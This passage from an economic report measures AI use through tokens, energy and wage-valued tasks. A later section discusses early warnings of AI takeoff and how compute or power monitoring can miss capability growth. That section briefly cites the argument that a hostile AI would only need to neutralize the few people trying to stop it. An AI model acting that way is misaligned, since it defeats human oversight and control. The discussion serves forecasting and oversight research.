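Most of the uncertainty in the compute estimates comes from prices. Measuring AI's work in tokens or joules would avoid the need for prices. Providers already count the tokens their models process because they bill by the token, and a meter can measure the joules.

### Why tokens are not uniform

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary of around 100,000 entries. Companies build their own vocabularies, so the same page can have a different number of tokens in different models. The number varies more between languages. Common English words are usually one token each, while a word in a language that is rare online may need several. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues at Oxford found in 2023 that the same text can take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

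Output length also depends on how a model works. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers bill it as output. Suppose one model answers a tax question in 300 tokens, and another writes 5,700 tokens of reasoning before giving the same 300-token answer. By token count, the second model has produced 20 times as much.

Agents inflate the count further, because a model must reread the whole record of a task at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files and takes 20 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens of notes and results. The finished record is 30,000 tokens long, but the model has read 390,000 tokens. Providers save work by caching, or storing and reusing text the model has already processed. Here 361,000 of the tokens read would come from the cache. If the provider charged a tenth of the normal price for those, the customer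 would pay the equivalent of about 65,000 tokens at the normal price.

Caching and the type of request both have a large effect on token counts. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) found that cached text had grown to between two-fifths and half of all tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a sample of OpenRouter requests from the summer and fall of 2026, coding requests averaged 61,007 tokens, agent requests 48,282, and other requests 9,477.

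An analyst could correct for some of this by weighting cached tokens less and output tokens more. But the obvious weights are the prices providers charge, and multiplying tokens by their prices just gives spending.

### Token totals from Google and China

The largest published totals come from Google and the Chinese government. Google reports how many tokens its customers process through its API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to its models. It reported more than 10 billion tokens a minute in its *Q4 earnings call*, up from 7 billion a quarter earlier. The figure passed 16 billion in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) and reached nearly 32 billion in October, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Across all its products, Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026.

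China's figures are larger still. The national radio network's website, 央广网, reported in *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲* (2026) that the country's daily use rose from about 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026. The financial news service Yicai (第一财经) reported in *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) that daily use had passed 500 trillion by November. The table converts the main totals to tokens per day.

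| Count | Date | Trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Google, API customers | Third quarter of 2025 | 10 |
| Google, API customers | First quarter of 2026 | 23 |
| Google, API customers | Third quarter of 2026 | 46 |
| Google, all products | May 2026 | 105 |
| OpenRouter | September 2026 | 18 |
| China | Early 2024 | 0.1 |
| China | March 2026 | 140 |
| China | November 2026 | More than 500 |

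All three counts rose fast in 2026, but at different rates, so estimates of how quickly AI use was growing could vary widely depending on the count used. Google's API traffic doubled from the first quarter to the third. China's total grew more than 3.5-fold between March and November, and OpenRouter's grew more than sixfold between March and September.

The totals are also hard to reconcile. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski estimated that the world used 5 to 7 quadrillion tokens a month in spring 2026. China's 140 trillion a day comes to about 4.2 quadrillion a month, so China and Google together would exceed that range even without OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. Either the world estimate is too low or the Chinese count includes tokens that the other counts leave out.

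Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, has called tokens an important yardstick for metering, pricing, trading and settling AI services, according to the technology news site TMTPost's *国家数据局：词元市场需求呈现爆发式增长* (2026). Tokens can serve these purposes because the buyer and seller of a particular model agree on what they are counting. No such agreement exists for a national total, which mixes long and short records, cached and fresh text, and strong and weak models.

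### OpenRouter as an indicator of AI use

The unevenness of tokens as a unit matters less when they serve only as an indicator. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski used data on 380 trillion tokens that OpenRouter's customers processed between January 2024 and April 2026, covering more than 400 models and millions of accounts. Because OpenRouter records paid requests, the data don't depend on users remembering how much AI they used.

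Their index combines the weekly growth rates of tokens, dollars spent and active users, weighted to capture as much of the three series' common movement as possible. The weights are similar (0.67 for tokens, 0.56 for dollars and 0.50 for users), and the index accounts for 56.5 percent of the series' combined variation. The rest is movement that the series don't share, such as a jump in tokens when a few heavy users run long tasks.

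To test whether the index was informative, they estimated how strongly each company's share price had moved with it over the previous 13 weeks, then sorted companies into five groups by this sensitivity. From March 2024 to March 2026, the most sensitive group outperformed the least sensitive by 0.6 percentage point a week. The gap was 0.49 point with tokens alone and 0.36 point with dollars alone. Tokens therefore did at least as well as spending by this test, although the differences are small for a sample of 108 weeks.

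The result suggests that investors learn something from growth in AI use, or from news that arrives at the same time. It doesn't show that a token is worth a fixed amount to anyone. Technology shares also boomed in this period, and controlling for semiconductor companies' returns reduces the gap to 0.35 point.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical AI users. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski warn that developers and other sophisticated users are probably overrepresented. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that programming accounts for half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies. An earlier study of 100 trillion tokens, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues' *State of AI* (2026), found heavy use for coding and roleplay. OpenRouter's data also exclude use of the ChatGPT app, such as a teacher planning lessons.

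The bias affects growth rates as well as levels. OpenRouter's monthly tokens rose from 21 trillion in September 2025 to 483 trillion a year later, a 23-fold increase. Google's API traffic rose less than fivefold over about the same period. Some of OpenRouter's growth must come from customers who moved there from other suppliers, or from a kind of work that is more common there. An index of weekly growth rates can't distinguish a new AI user from an existing user who has switched suppliers.

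### Tokenmaxxing

In early 2026 some companies began to treat token use as a sign of good work. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) describes how Amazon ranked employees on a leaderboard by token use and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. People called the practice "tokenmaxxing". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, said something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

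Within months, companies were facing large token bills. One employee at an unnamed company spent more than $150,000 on tokens in a month. A consultant at Bain & Company told the Associated Press that her clients' token costs were doubling almost every other month. She said that at $200 a month per developer, a company with 20,000 developers spends $4 million a month. Uber limited each employee to $1,500 a month after a senior executive said that AI's productivity gains were unclear compared with its cost. According to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026), by June AT&T, Meta and Walmart were also limiting use, and Amazon had dropped its leaderboard.

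Cox (2026) reported in *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* that, according to leaked audio from the consulting firm Accenture, a big source of token use was people converting PDF files into presentation slides. A model has to read the entire file to do this, so a routine chore can use as many tokens as a difficult problem.

Like China's energy-saving quotas, the leaderboards encouraged people to target the number itself, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Tokens are especially prone to this because using more of them takes no effort. An employee can climb a leaderboard by leaving an agent to reread the same files overnight. Before the leaderboards, a team's token count probably gave some indication of how much it was experimenting with AI.

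The evidence that the extra tokens were wasted comes mostly from executives' remarks, not from comparisons of heavy and light users. Some heavy use may have been worthwhile, and some of the companies may simply have budgeted badly. The cutbacks also created a new problem for using tokens as an indicator, because many firms now send easy requests to cheaper models, a practice called routing. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) quotes the Bain consultant's complaint that companies had used one of Anthropic's more capable models for everything, including emails. When a firm moves its emails to a cheaper model, its spending falls sharply, but its token count may not change.

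### How "Joules-to-GDP" values AI work

Energy avoids several of these problems. A meter records the energy used by hidden reasoning, cached text and failed attempts, in any language and for any model. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, October 2026), a Stanford-led study, combined energy readings with an estimate of the work's value.

They used 220 tasks from GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025. The tasks come from real professional work in 44 occupations, with five tasks for each. One accounting task, for example, is to produce a profit and loss statement for a music tour. Each task comes with source files, a finished version by a human expert, and a record of how long the expert took.

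Zeinali and colleagues valued a task at the expert's time multiplied by the median hourly wage in the occupation. To decide whether the AI had earned that value, they gave both versions to another model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, without telling it which was which. If the judge preferred the AI's version or called a tie, the AI received the full value. Otherwise it received nothing. They then subtracted the cost of running the model, including on the failed tasks, and divided by energy:

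net value per joule = (value of successful tasks − cost of all tasks) / energy used on all tasks

Suppose two tasks would each take an accountant three hours at $40 an hour. A model succeeds at one and fails at the other, and each attempt costs $2 and uses 0.4 megajoules (MJ). The completed task is worth $120, and the two attempts together cost $4 and use 0.8 MJ, so the net value is $116, or $145 per megajoule. The study also calculated the hours of expert time saved per megajoule.

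Software sampled the power used by the AI chips, processors and memory every 0.2 seconds, from just before a batch of tasks started until the last one finished. Tasks ran 20 at a time, as they might on a commercial service, and the researchers divided the power at each moment equally among the tasks still running. They then averaged the results across occupations, weighting them by each sector's share of GDP and each occupation's share of employment, which is why the paper's title includes "GDP".

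### Returns for five models

To meter the energy, the researchers had to run the models themselves, so they chose five that anyone can download.

| Model | Value earned per task | Running cost | Net value | Energy (MJ) | Net value per MJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | $74.19 | $1.92 | $72.27 | 0.430 | $168 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $67.81 | $4.12 | $63.69 | 0.516 | $123 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $41.38 | $0.86 | $40.52 | 0.097 | $418 |
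| GPT-OSS 120B | $39.73 | $1.98 | $37.75 | 0.137 | $276 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | $35.88 | $1.12 | $34.76 | 0.103 | $336 |

The return per megajoule differs more than threefold between models on the same tasks. The two models that produced the most value per task had the lowest returns per megajoule. Gemma produced a little over half as much value as GLM 5.2 but used less than a quarter of the energy.

Some of the difference comes from the hardware. Four of the models ran on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and GLM 5.2 ran on eight of the newer H200s. When the researchers ran Qwen on a single H100, its return rose from $123 to $402 per megajoule. Eight chips finished the tasks only 22 percent sooner than one, because some steps must wait for others, and all eight drew power throughout. On one of Nvidia's B200 chips, Qwen returned $535 per megajoule, more than any model in the table. The choice of hardware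 can therefore matter as much as the choice of model, so the table does not reliably rank the models.

GLM 5.2 used an average of 0.43 MJ, or 0.12 kilowatt-hours, per task. At the 7 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour that American industrial customers pay, the electricity costs about a cent, while the net value is about $72. Most of the $1.92 running cost is for renting chips and other hardware. A human expert's laptop uses a similar amount of energy. GDPval's median task takes an expert 2.3 hours, and a laptop drawing 30 watts for that long uses about 0.25 MJ.

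Because electricity costs so little compared with the value of the work, a firm with plenty of power should give almost no weight to the return per joule. Switching from GLM 5.2 to Gemma would save less than a cent of electricity per task and lose about $32 of net value. Electricity would have to cost about $340 more per kilowatt-hour before the switch paid off.

The answer changes when power is scarce. Suppose a site has only 43 MJ to use. It could run GLM 5.2 on 100 tasks and gain about $7,200, or run Gemma on about 440 tasks and gain about $18,000. But this assumes the site has 440 tasks worth doing. With only 100, GLM 5.2 is still the better choice.

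### Comparing AI with experts who use AI

Zeinali and colleagues repeated the valuation with experts who had used Anthropic's Claude models to do the same tasks. GLM 5.2's return fell 70 percent, from $168 to $50 per megajoule, although its work and electricity use were the same.

The return fell for two reasons. Experts with AI produced better work, so GLM 5.2 matched them only about half as often. The experts also took about 23 percent less time, so each success replaced fewer paid hours. Comparing GLM 5.2 with the better work but keeping the original times lowers the return to $69. Using the shorter times as well lowers it to $50. The time saving is less certain than the improvement in quality, since its 95 percent interval includes zero.

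The $168 figure is relevant to a firm whose staff don't use AI, and the $50 figure to one whose staff already do. As more people work with AI, the lower figure applies to more of the economy, so the measured value of a joule can fall just because AI has spread. The comparison also leaves out the energy Claude used to help the experts, which the researchers could not measure.

### Why value per joule still needs dollars

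"Joules-to-GDP" measures what the AI uses in physical units, but it values the output in dollars based on wages. Valuing the same tasks at mean instead of median wages raises GLM 5.2's return from $168 to $195 per megajoule. If AI competition halved software developers' pay, the measured value of a joule used on software would fall by about half, even if the software were just as good.

The study also ranks occupations by two measures that don't use dollars, successful tasks per megajoule and hours saved per megajoule. Protective service work, such as writing up an investigation, ranks first by successful tasks, engineering by hours saved, and software development by net value. Choosing among these rankings requires deciding how a good police report compares with a good website. Wages provide an imperfect way to compare them, since the median wage of a social worker, for example, may be a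 poor measure of what a report is worth to the child it protects.

The token count and the energy reading fit together in a simple identity:

value per joule = tokens per joule × value per token

Engineers can measure tokens per joule precisely, but better metering will not help estimate the value per token, which is the hard part of measuring AI's economic contribution.

The $72 is an estimate of what an expert's time would have cost. As Zeinali and colleagues acknowledge, it is not a contribution to GDP either. If many companies could produce the same report for $2, competition would push its price toward $2. New customers would probably not have paid the old price, as with SemiAnalysis's cheap literature reviews.

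### Limits of the study

The judge's verdicts are uncertain. In a blind review of 32 GLM 5.2 tasks, human experts agreed with the judge on 23, or 72 percent. The model is also inconsistent. When GLM 5.2 attempted every task twice, both attempts received the same verdict on only 78 percent of tasks.

Inconsistent results are costly for a customer who can't tell good ones from bad. The study's cost figures exclude checking the work and any harm a bad result might do. If an expert earning $40 an hour took half an hour to check each result, that would add $20 to the $1.92 cost of running the model. The researchers also applied a stricter standard, in which they ran each task four times and gave credit only if at least three attempts matched an expert who had used AI. By that standard, GLM 5.2 earned $7.71 per task and cost $7.92, so its net value was slightly negative.

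The energy figures leave out cooling, other building use, and model training. A commercial service with more requests per chip would probably use less energy per task than the study found. The five models are also not the strongest available, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't let outsiders meter their best ones. Results for individual jobs are very rough because the study used only five tasks per occupation. General managers' tasks returned $1,271 per megajoule, and office supervisors' tasks returned $6.

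### Energy per query and the rebound effect

The energy needed for a given task is falling quickly. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, a 33-fold reduction in a year. "Joules-to-GDP" shares some authors with an earlier proposal for a measure called intelligence per watt, which divides a model's accuracy on a set of questions by the power it draws. The researchers found that this measure improved 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025 for models small enough to run on a personal computer. Intelligence per watt doesn't require dollar values, but it counts a correct answer to a trivia question the same as a correct answer about a drug dose.

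These trends hold the kind of request fixed, but requests are getting bigger. GLM 5.2 used an average of 119 watt-hours per professional task, about 500 times as much as Google's median prompt. If people move from asking questions to handing over whole tasks, the average energy per request can rise even as each kind of request uses less.

Cheaper tokens also encourage people to use more of them, which economists call the rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when England was burning more coal even as its steam engines became more efficient. Litowitz and colleagues argue that the same is happening with AI. They cite the surge in demand after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025 at about a tenth of the usual running cost.

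Whether efficiency reduces total energy use depends on how much demand grows:

total energy = energy per token × number of tokens

If energy per token falls tenfold, total energy use halves when people use five times as many tokens and triples when they use 30 times as many. Recent evidence suggests that demand is growing faster than efficiency. Constantin reports that companies' AI bills tripled even as token prices collapsed, so their token use must have more than tripled. *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026), from the business news site National Business Daily (每经网), reports that China's internet data services industry used more than 60 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2026 by mid-September, over 40 percent more than in the same period of 2025.

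But lower prices explain only part of the growth. On OpenRouter, tokens used by agents grew about 200-fold between September 2025 and September 2026, while other tokens grew less than sixfold. Agentic use grew rapidly after Anthropic released a much more capable version of its coding tool, Claude Code, at the end of September 2025. People were buying a new kind of service as well as more of what had become cheaper. Calling all of the growth a rebound would overstate the effect of efficiency and wrongly imply that inefficient chips would have kept energy use down.

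Efficiency gains affect token counts and electricity use differently. If a tenfold gain in tokens per joule leads to a tenfold increase in use, the token count rises tenfold and electricity use doesn't change. AI's economic contribution may have grown tenfold or not at all, depending on what the extra tokens were used for.

### A physical budget for tokens

Litowitz and colleagues calculated how many tokens the available electricity could produce. They followed the physicist David MacKay, who tested energy policies by converting every source and use of energy into kilowatt-hours per person per day. For AI, they started with a high projection of 326 terawatt-hours for US AI electricity use in 2028 and divided it by 0.0005 watt-hours per token:

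326 × 10¹² watt-hours / 0.0005 watt-hours per token = 6.5 × 10¹⁷ tokens a year

That is about 225,000 tokens per day for each of 8 billion people, roughly the length of a novel. By their estimate, people used an average of about 125 tokens per day in mid-2024, or about a paragraph.

That gap has narrowed quickly. China's 500 trillion tokens a day and the 105 trillion a day that Google was processing in May 2026 already equal about a third of the 2028 budget. The comparison is loose because the budget covers only American electricity, and its energy figure is for output tokens, not input tokens.

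Chinese electricity data show how much this distinction matters. At 0.0005 watt-hours each, 500 trillion tokens a day would take 250 million kilowatt-hours. China's whole internet data services industry, including ordinary websites and storage, used about that much per day in the first eight months of 2026. The average token in the Chinese total must therefore use much less energy than the budget assumes, probably because most of those tokens are text that models read, much of it from a cache.

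The budget also depends on efficiency, which Litowitz and colleagues deliberately held at its 2024 level. If energy per token fell tenfold, the same electricity would produce 2.25 million tokens per person per day. Physics allows much larger gains. Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, implies a floor of about 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per token at room temperature, and actual models use about 1.8 joules, roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ times as much. The budget also allocates all AI electricity to inference. If training took 30 to 40 percent, the 225,000 tokens would shrink to between 135,000 and 160,000.

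Converting tokens to joules helps check claims about supply. Someone who predicts that everyone on Earth will soon have agents using 10 million tokens a day also has to predict a large gain in efficiency or a large increase in power supply. A utility can use the same conversion to estimate how much electricity a given amount of AI use would need.

The energy budget is a poor measure of value because energy is such a small part of what a token costs. Generating a million output tokens takes about 0.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs 4 cents at industrial prices. Buyers on OpenRouter paid $2 to $4 for a million output tokens in 2025, so electricity accounted for 1 or 2 percent of the price. Litowitz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, arguing that once tokens are plentiful, the main constraint is knowing which questions are worth asking.

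## Compute and energy as early signs of capability growth

Researchers who worry about losing control of AI want early warning that it is becoming much more powerful, so that governments and companies have time to act. Their debate over which measure to use began with GDP.

### GDP and the speed of takeoff

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming amount. According to AI Impacts, a research group, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last, from minutes or days for a fast one to decades or centuries for a slow one. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic output, in which takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, while the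 current rate of about 3 percent doubles the economy in 23 years.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He thought that before anyone built an incredibly powerful AI, companies would be selling weaker ones that had already transformed the economy, so GDP would give some years of warning.

Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that faster GDP growth could come too late to warn of the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe. Advances in AI would cause both the growth and the loss of that ability, but different advances may cause each, with different delays. Capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs $1 million a day is no use for replacing office workers, but a political faction might gladly pay for its advice. Rival governments could keep their best systems off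 the market. Building factories and getting past regulators takes years, while a hostile AI would only need to neutralize the few people trying to stop it.

Kokotajlo preferred to judge an AI takeoff by conditions before the point of no return. He asked whether small failures would come first, whether the public would be alarmed, and whether several projects would share the lead. No statistical office publishes data on these conditions, which limits their use as early warnings.

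Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. A commenter on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum post replied that growth was already extraordinary by 1700. Britain's population had been growing about 0.14 percent a year. At that rate, the world's population would have multiplied about 4,000 times between 5000 BC and AD 1000, while common estimates put the actual increase nearer 50 times. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought. In a later review of the essay he stood by his conclusion and reported that Christiano was unconvinced. Christiano argued that AI products will take far less time to develop than earlier products did, so they can speed up the economy before much better versions exist.

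How much warning GDP gives also depends on how fast AI output grows. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, argued that steady technical progress could show up suddenly in GDP. A reply considered the case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is the sum of human and AI output. The table extends that calculation, holding human output at 100.

| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the four years before |
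|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 200 | 185% |
| 3-fold | 100 | 98% |
| 5-fold | 33 | 33% |
| 10-fold | 12.5 | 12% |

Takeoff is slow by Christiano's test only if AI output grows about threefold a year or less. Korinek and McKelvey estimated that in 2025 US spending on AI compute grew 2.4-fold, while quality-adjusted output grew more than twentyfold. The first figure points to a slow takeoff and the second to a very fast one, so applying the test requires settling the argument over deflators.

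If AI can't replace people everywhere, GDP may not double quickly, because chained growth stays modest as long as some services, such as haircuts, remain scarce. Regulation could have the same effect. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, another LessWrong post, considers the possibility that governments will keep AI out of housing and medicine. It also raises the question of which statistic would have shown computers replacing typists. Payroll data would have shown it once the typists were gone, but sales of word processors would have shown it sooner.

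### The case for watching compute

The case for using compute as an early sign of AI capability growth rests on three claims: more compute produces more capable models, outsiders can see compute accumulate before those models exist, and GDP responds later than both compute and capability.

The evidence that capability rises with compute is unusually good. Researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, among them the physicist Jared Kaplan, found in 2020 that a language model's loss falls smoothly as training compute rises. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen. The relationship was roughly:

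loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore lowered loss by about 11 percent. Modest drops in loss have accompanied large gains in what models can do. In November 2026, OpenAI published its own loss curve going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both curves fall over time.

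AI companies are rapidly buying more compute. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In the same quarter Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them. Their combined capacity equals that of 2 million H100s, or about 13 percent of the world's stock of AI computing capacity in January.

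Compute and energy figures arrive early because a chip has to be made, shipped, installed and powered before it can train a model, and a company then spends months training and testing the model before releasing it.

GDP is a later sign of capability growth than compute and energy, except for its investment component, which counts much the same hardware in dollars as data centers are built. The gains to people who use AI enter GDP later, if the accounts record them at all.

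### Power and satellite images

Large data centers are hard to hide. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site needs cooling equipment in proportion to its power, and most of that equipment stands outdoors or on the roof. Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers database, which began in November 2025, combines satellite images with building permits and company announcements. Its analysts find the cooling units, count the fans and estimate how much heat they can remove. They compare images from different dates to track construction. Sites that reach a gigawatt do so roughly one to four years after groundbreaking, so construction gives considerable advance notice of new capacity.

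Estimating a site's compute from its cooling capacity requires a guess about how efficient its chips are. A site with cooling for 300 megawatts could hold 200,000 H100s at about 1.5 kilowatts each. With chips that do twice as much work per watt, the same site would have the compute of 400,000 H100s. That gain is realistic, since the work per watt of OpenAI's fleet nearly doubled in two years.

This method works across borders, where company filings and official statistics are less useful. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Heat can also reveal activity that a utility's meter doesn't record. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial thermal images showing that most of the gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site were running.

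Images don't show who is using the chips or for what. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The world's stock of chips could therefore grow enormously without the leading labs getting any of the new ones. They could also double their compute in a year when the total barely grew, by renting chips that other companies had been using.

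Detailed power readings might separate training from inference. During a training run, thousands of chips calculate in step and then pause together to exchange results, so a site's power use can swing sharply within seconds. Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia described these swings in 2025 as a problem for the grid. But companies are smoothing them with batteries and dummy calculations, which removes this sign of training. A training run can also be larger than any single building could support, because companies can split it across several data centers, as Google did with its first Gemini models.

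### Better models from less training compute

OpenAI's 2025 releases are the clearest example of a more capable model being trained with less compute. GPT-4.5, released in February, was the company's largest model up to that point, but many users found it only modestly better than earlier ones. GPT-5, released in August, was clearly stronger, although researchers at Epoch AI estimated that it took less compute to train. OpenAI had found that it could gain more from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and developers reward successful attempts. Forecasts based on training compute would have overestimated GPT-4.5's capability and underestimated GPT-5's.

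Better methods can also reduce the compute needed for training. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on many benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. If algorithms improve at the pace Korinek and McKelvey assume, a company could train the equivalent of a model 2.8 times as large each year without buying more chips.

A model can improve even after training has finished if it uses more compute on each answer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early that this would undermine laws that assume capability comes from scale in pretraining. He was right about this extra source of gains, but his suggestion that pretraining might be reaching its limits looks doubtful now that loss has kept falling.

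*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of research skill, tested Claude Opus 5.0 at several levels of effort. In the most demanding setup, the model had to keep thinking while each experiment ran, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It began making numerical predictions before seeing results and listing conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its efficiency rose 38 percent above its previous best, at a 53 percent higher cost, and was statistically indistinguishable from that of its successor, Opus 5.5. The improvement is uncertain, since its 95 percent interval runs from a 14 percent loss to a 118 percent gain. The model received no additional training.

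### Task length

Testing models directly avoids having to guess their abilities from their inputs. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates a task's length to a model's chance of completing it. The length at which the model succeeds half the time is its time horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR also reports the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This length is always much shorter, and is more useful to someone deciding how much work to hand over without checking it.

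In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that time horizons were doubling about every four months, whereas each doubling had previously taken about seven. The time horizon of Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, was only about four minutes.

Part of this acceleration may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and projected that it would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of compute spending. If reinforcement learning starts at 1 percent of a lab's training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total triples, its share reaches 3 percent after one year, 11 percent after two and 37 percent after three. It can't then grow tenfold again while the total only triples, because it would exceed the total. An outsider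 counting chips would see only the total tripling each year and could not detect the acceleration or its end.

Time horizons have their own weakness because measuring them requires tasks longer than the models can manage. METR's January 2026 update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Few people can write, test and time a task that lasts a month, and models improve while the task is being developed.

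### TasteVal and research skill

Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark measures how well AI does AI research, which would matter more than most office work. Its eight problems include choosing training data, training small language models and defending models against hostile prompts. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so the tested model's coding skill doesn't affect its score. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules with the same AI coder, and the best human attempt at each problem is the standard.

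compute multiplier = compute the expert needed for a given score / compute the model needed for the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it typically reached the same score with less than half the compute. GPT-4, from 2023, has a multiplier of 0.03. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single figure because results differ enormously between problems. The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier is 1.15 to 4.37. The 24 human participants were also spread over eight problems, so the best human result on each was the best of only about three.

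Scores at the end of the 40 hours have grown more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023 with no significant acceleration. Both trends can be true because research has diminishing returns. Suppose an expert scores 90 after 20 hours and 100 after 40. A model that is slightly better throughout might score 100 after 20 hours and 110 after 40. Its final score is 10 percent higher than the expert's, but its compute multiplier is 2.

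TasteVal also covers only part of what research involves. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so the lack of novelty may be due as much to the 40-hour problems as to the models. When the researchers withheld the scoring rule, which real research often lacks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though with only four problems that drop was not statistically significant. TasteVal also doesn't test running experiments on thousands of chips at once, as leading labs do, or deciding which problems are worth working on.

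### How much of the research AI leads

Labs can also report how much of their research AI already does. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

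IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26 percent of its internal AI research and development work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means that AI does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, and none was fully autonomous.

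The jump from under 1 to 26 percent in six months is large, but a model rated work by its own model family, and a count of tasks doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Staff surveys are no better. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people are poor judges of such questions. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

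Code output can mislead in the same direction. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that an eightfold rise in code does not necessarily make research eight times as fast. If writing code took half of a researcher's time and now takes an eighth as long, the whole job is only about 1.8 times as fast. The rest of the researcher's work becomes a bottleneck, as the lawyer's meetings do in the law firm example.

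METR got closer to the real pace by using internal data and employee interviews for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the data covered about 11 weeks and that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A summary by the organization Globaia adds that METR would not be surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times, attributes about 80 percent of it to AI, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

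This is the best-documented case so far of an acceleration that would not have shown up in a compute count. Growth in global AI computing capacity had, if anything, slowed, from threefold in 2025 to 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, and US GDP growth was ordinary.

### Faster research on fixed hardware

Compute is a good early sign as long as labs need more of it to move faster. Better research weakens that link:

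research progress = compute used for experiments × progress per unit of compute

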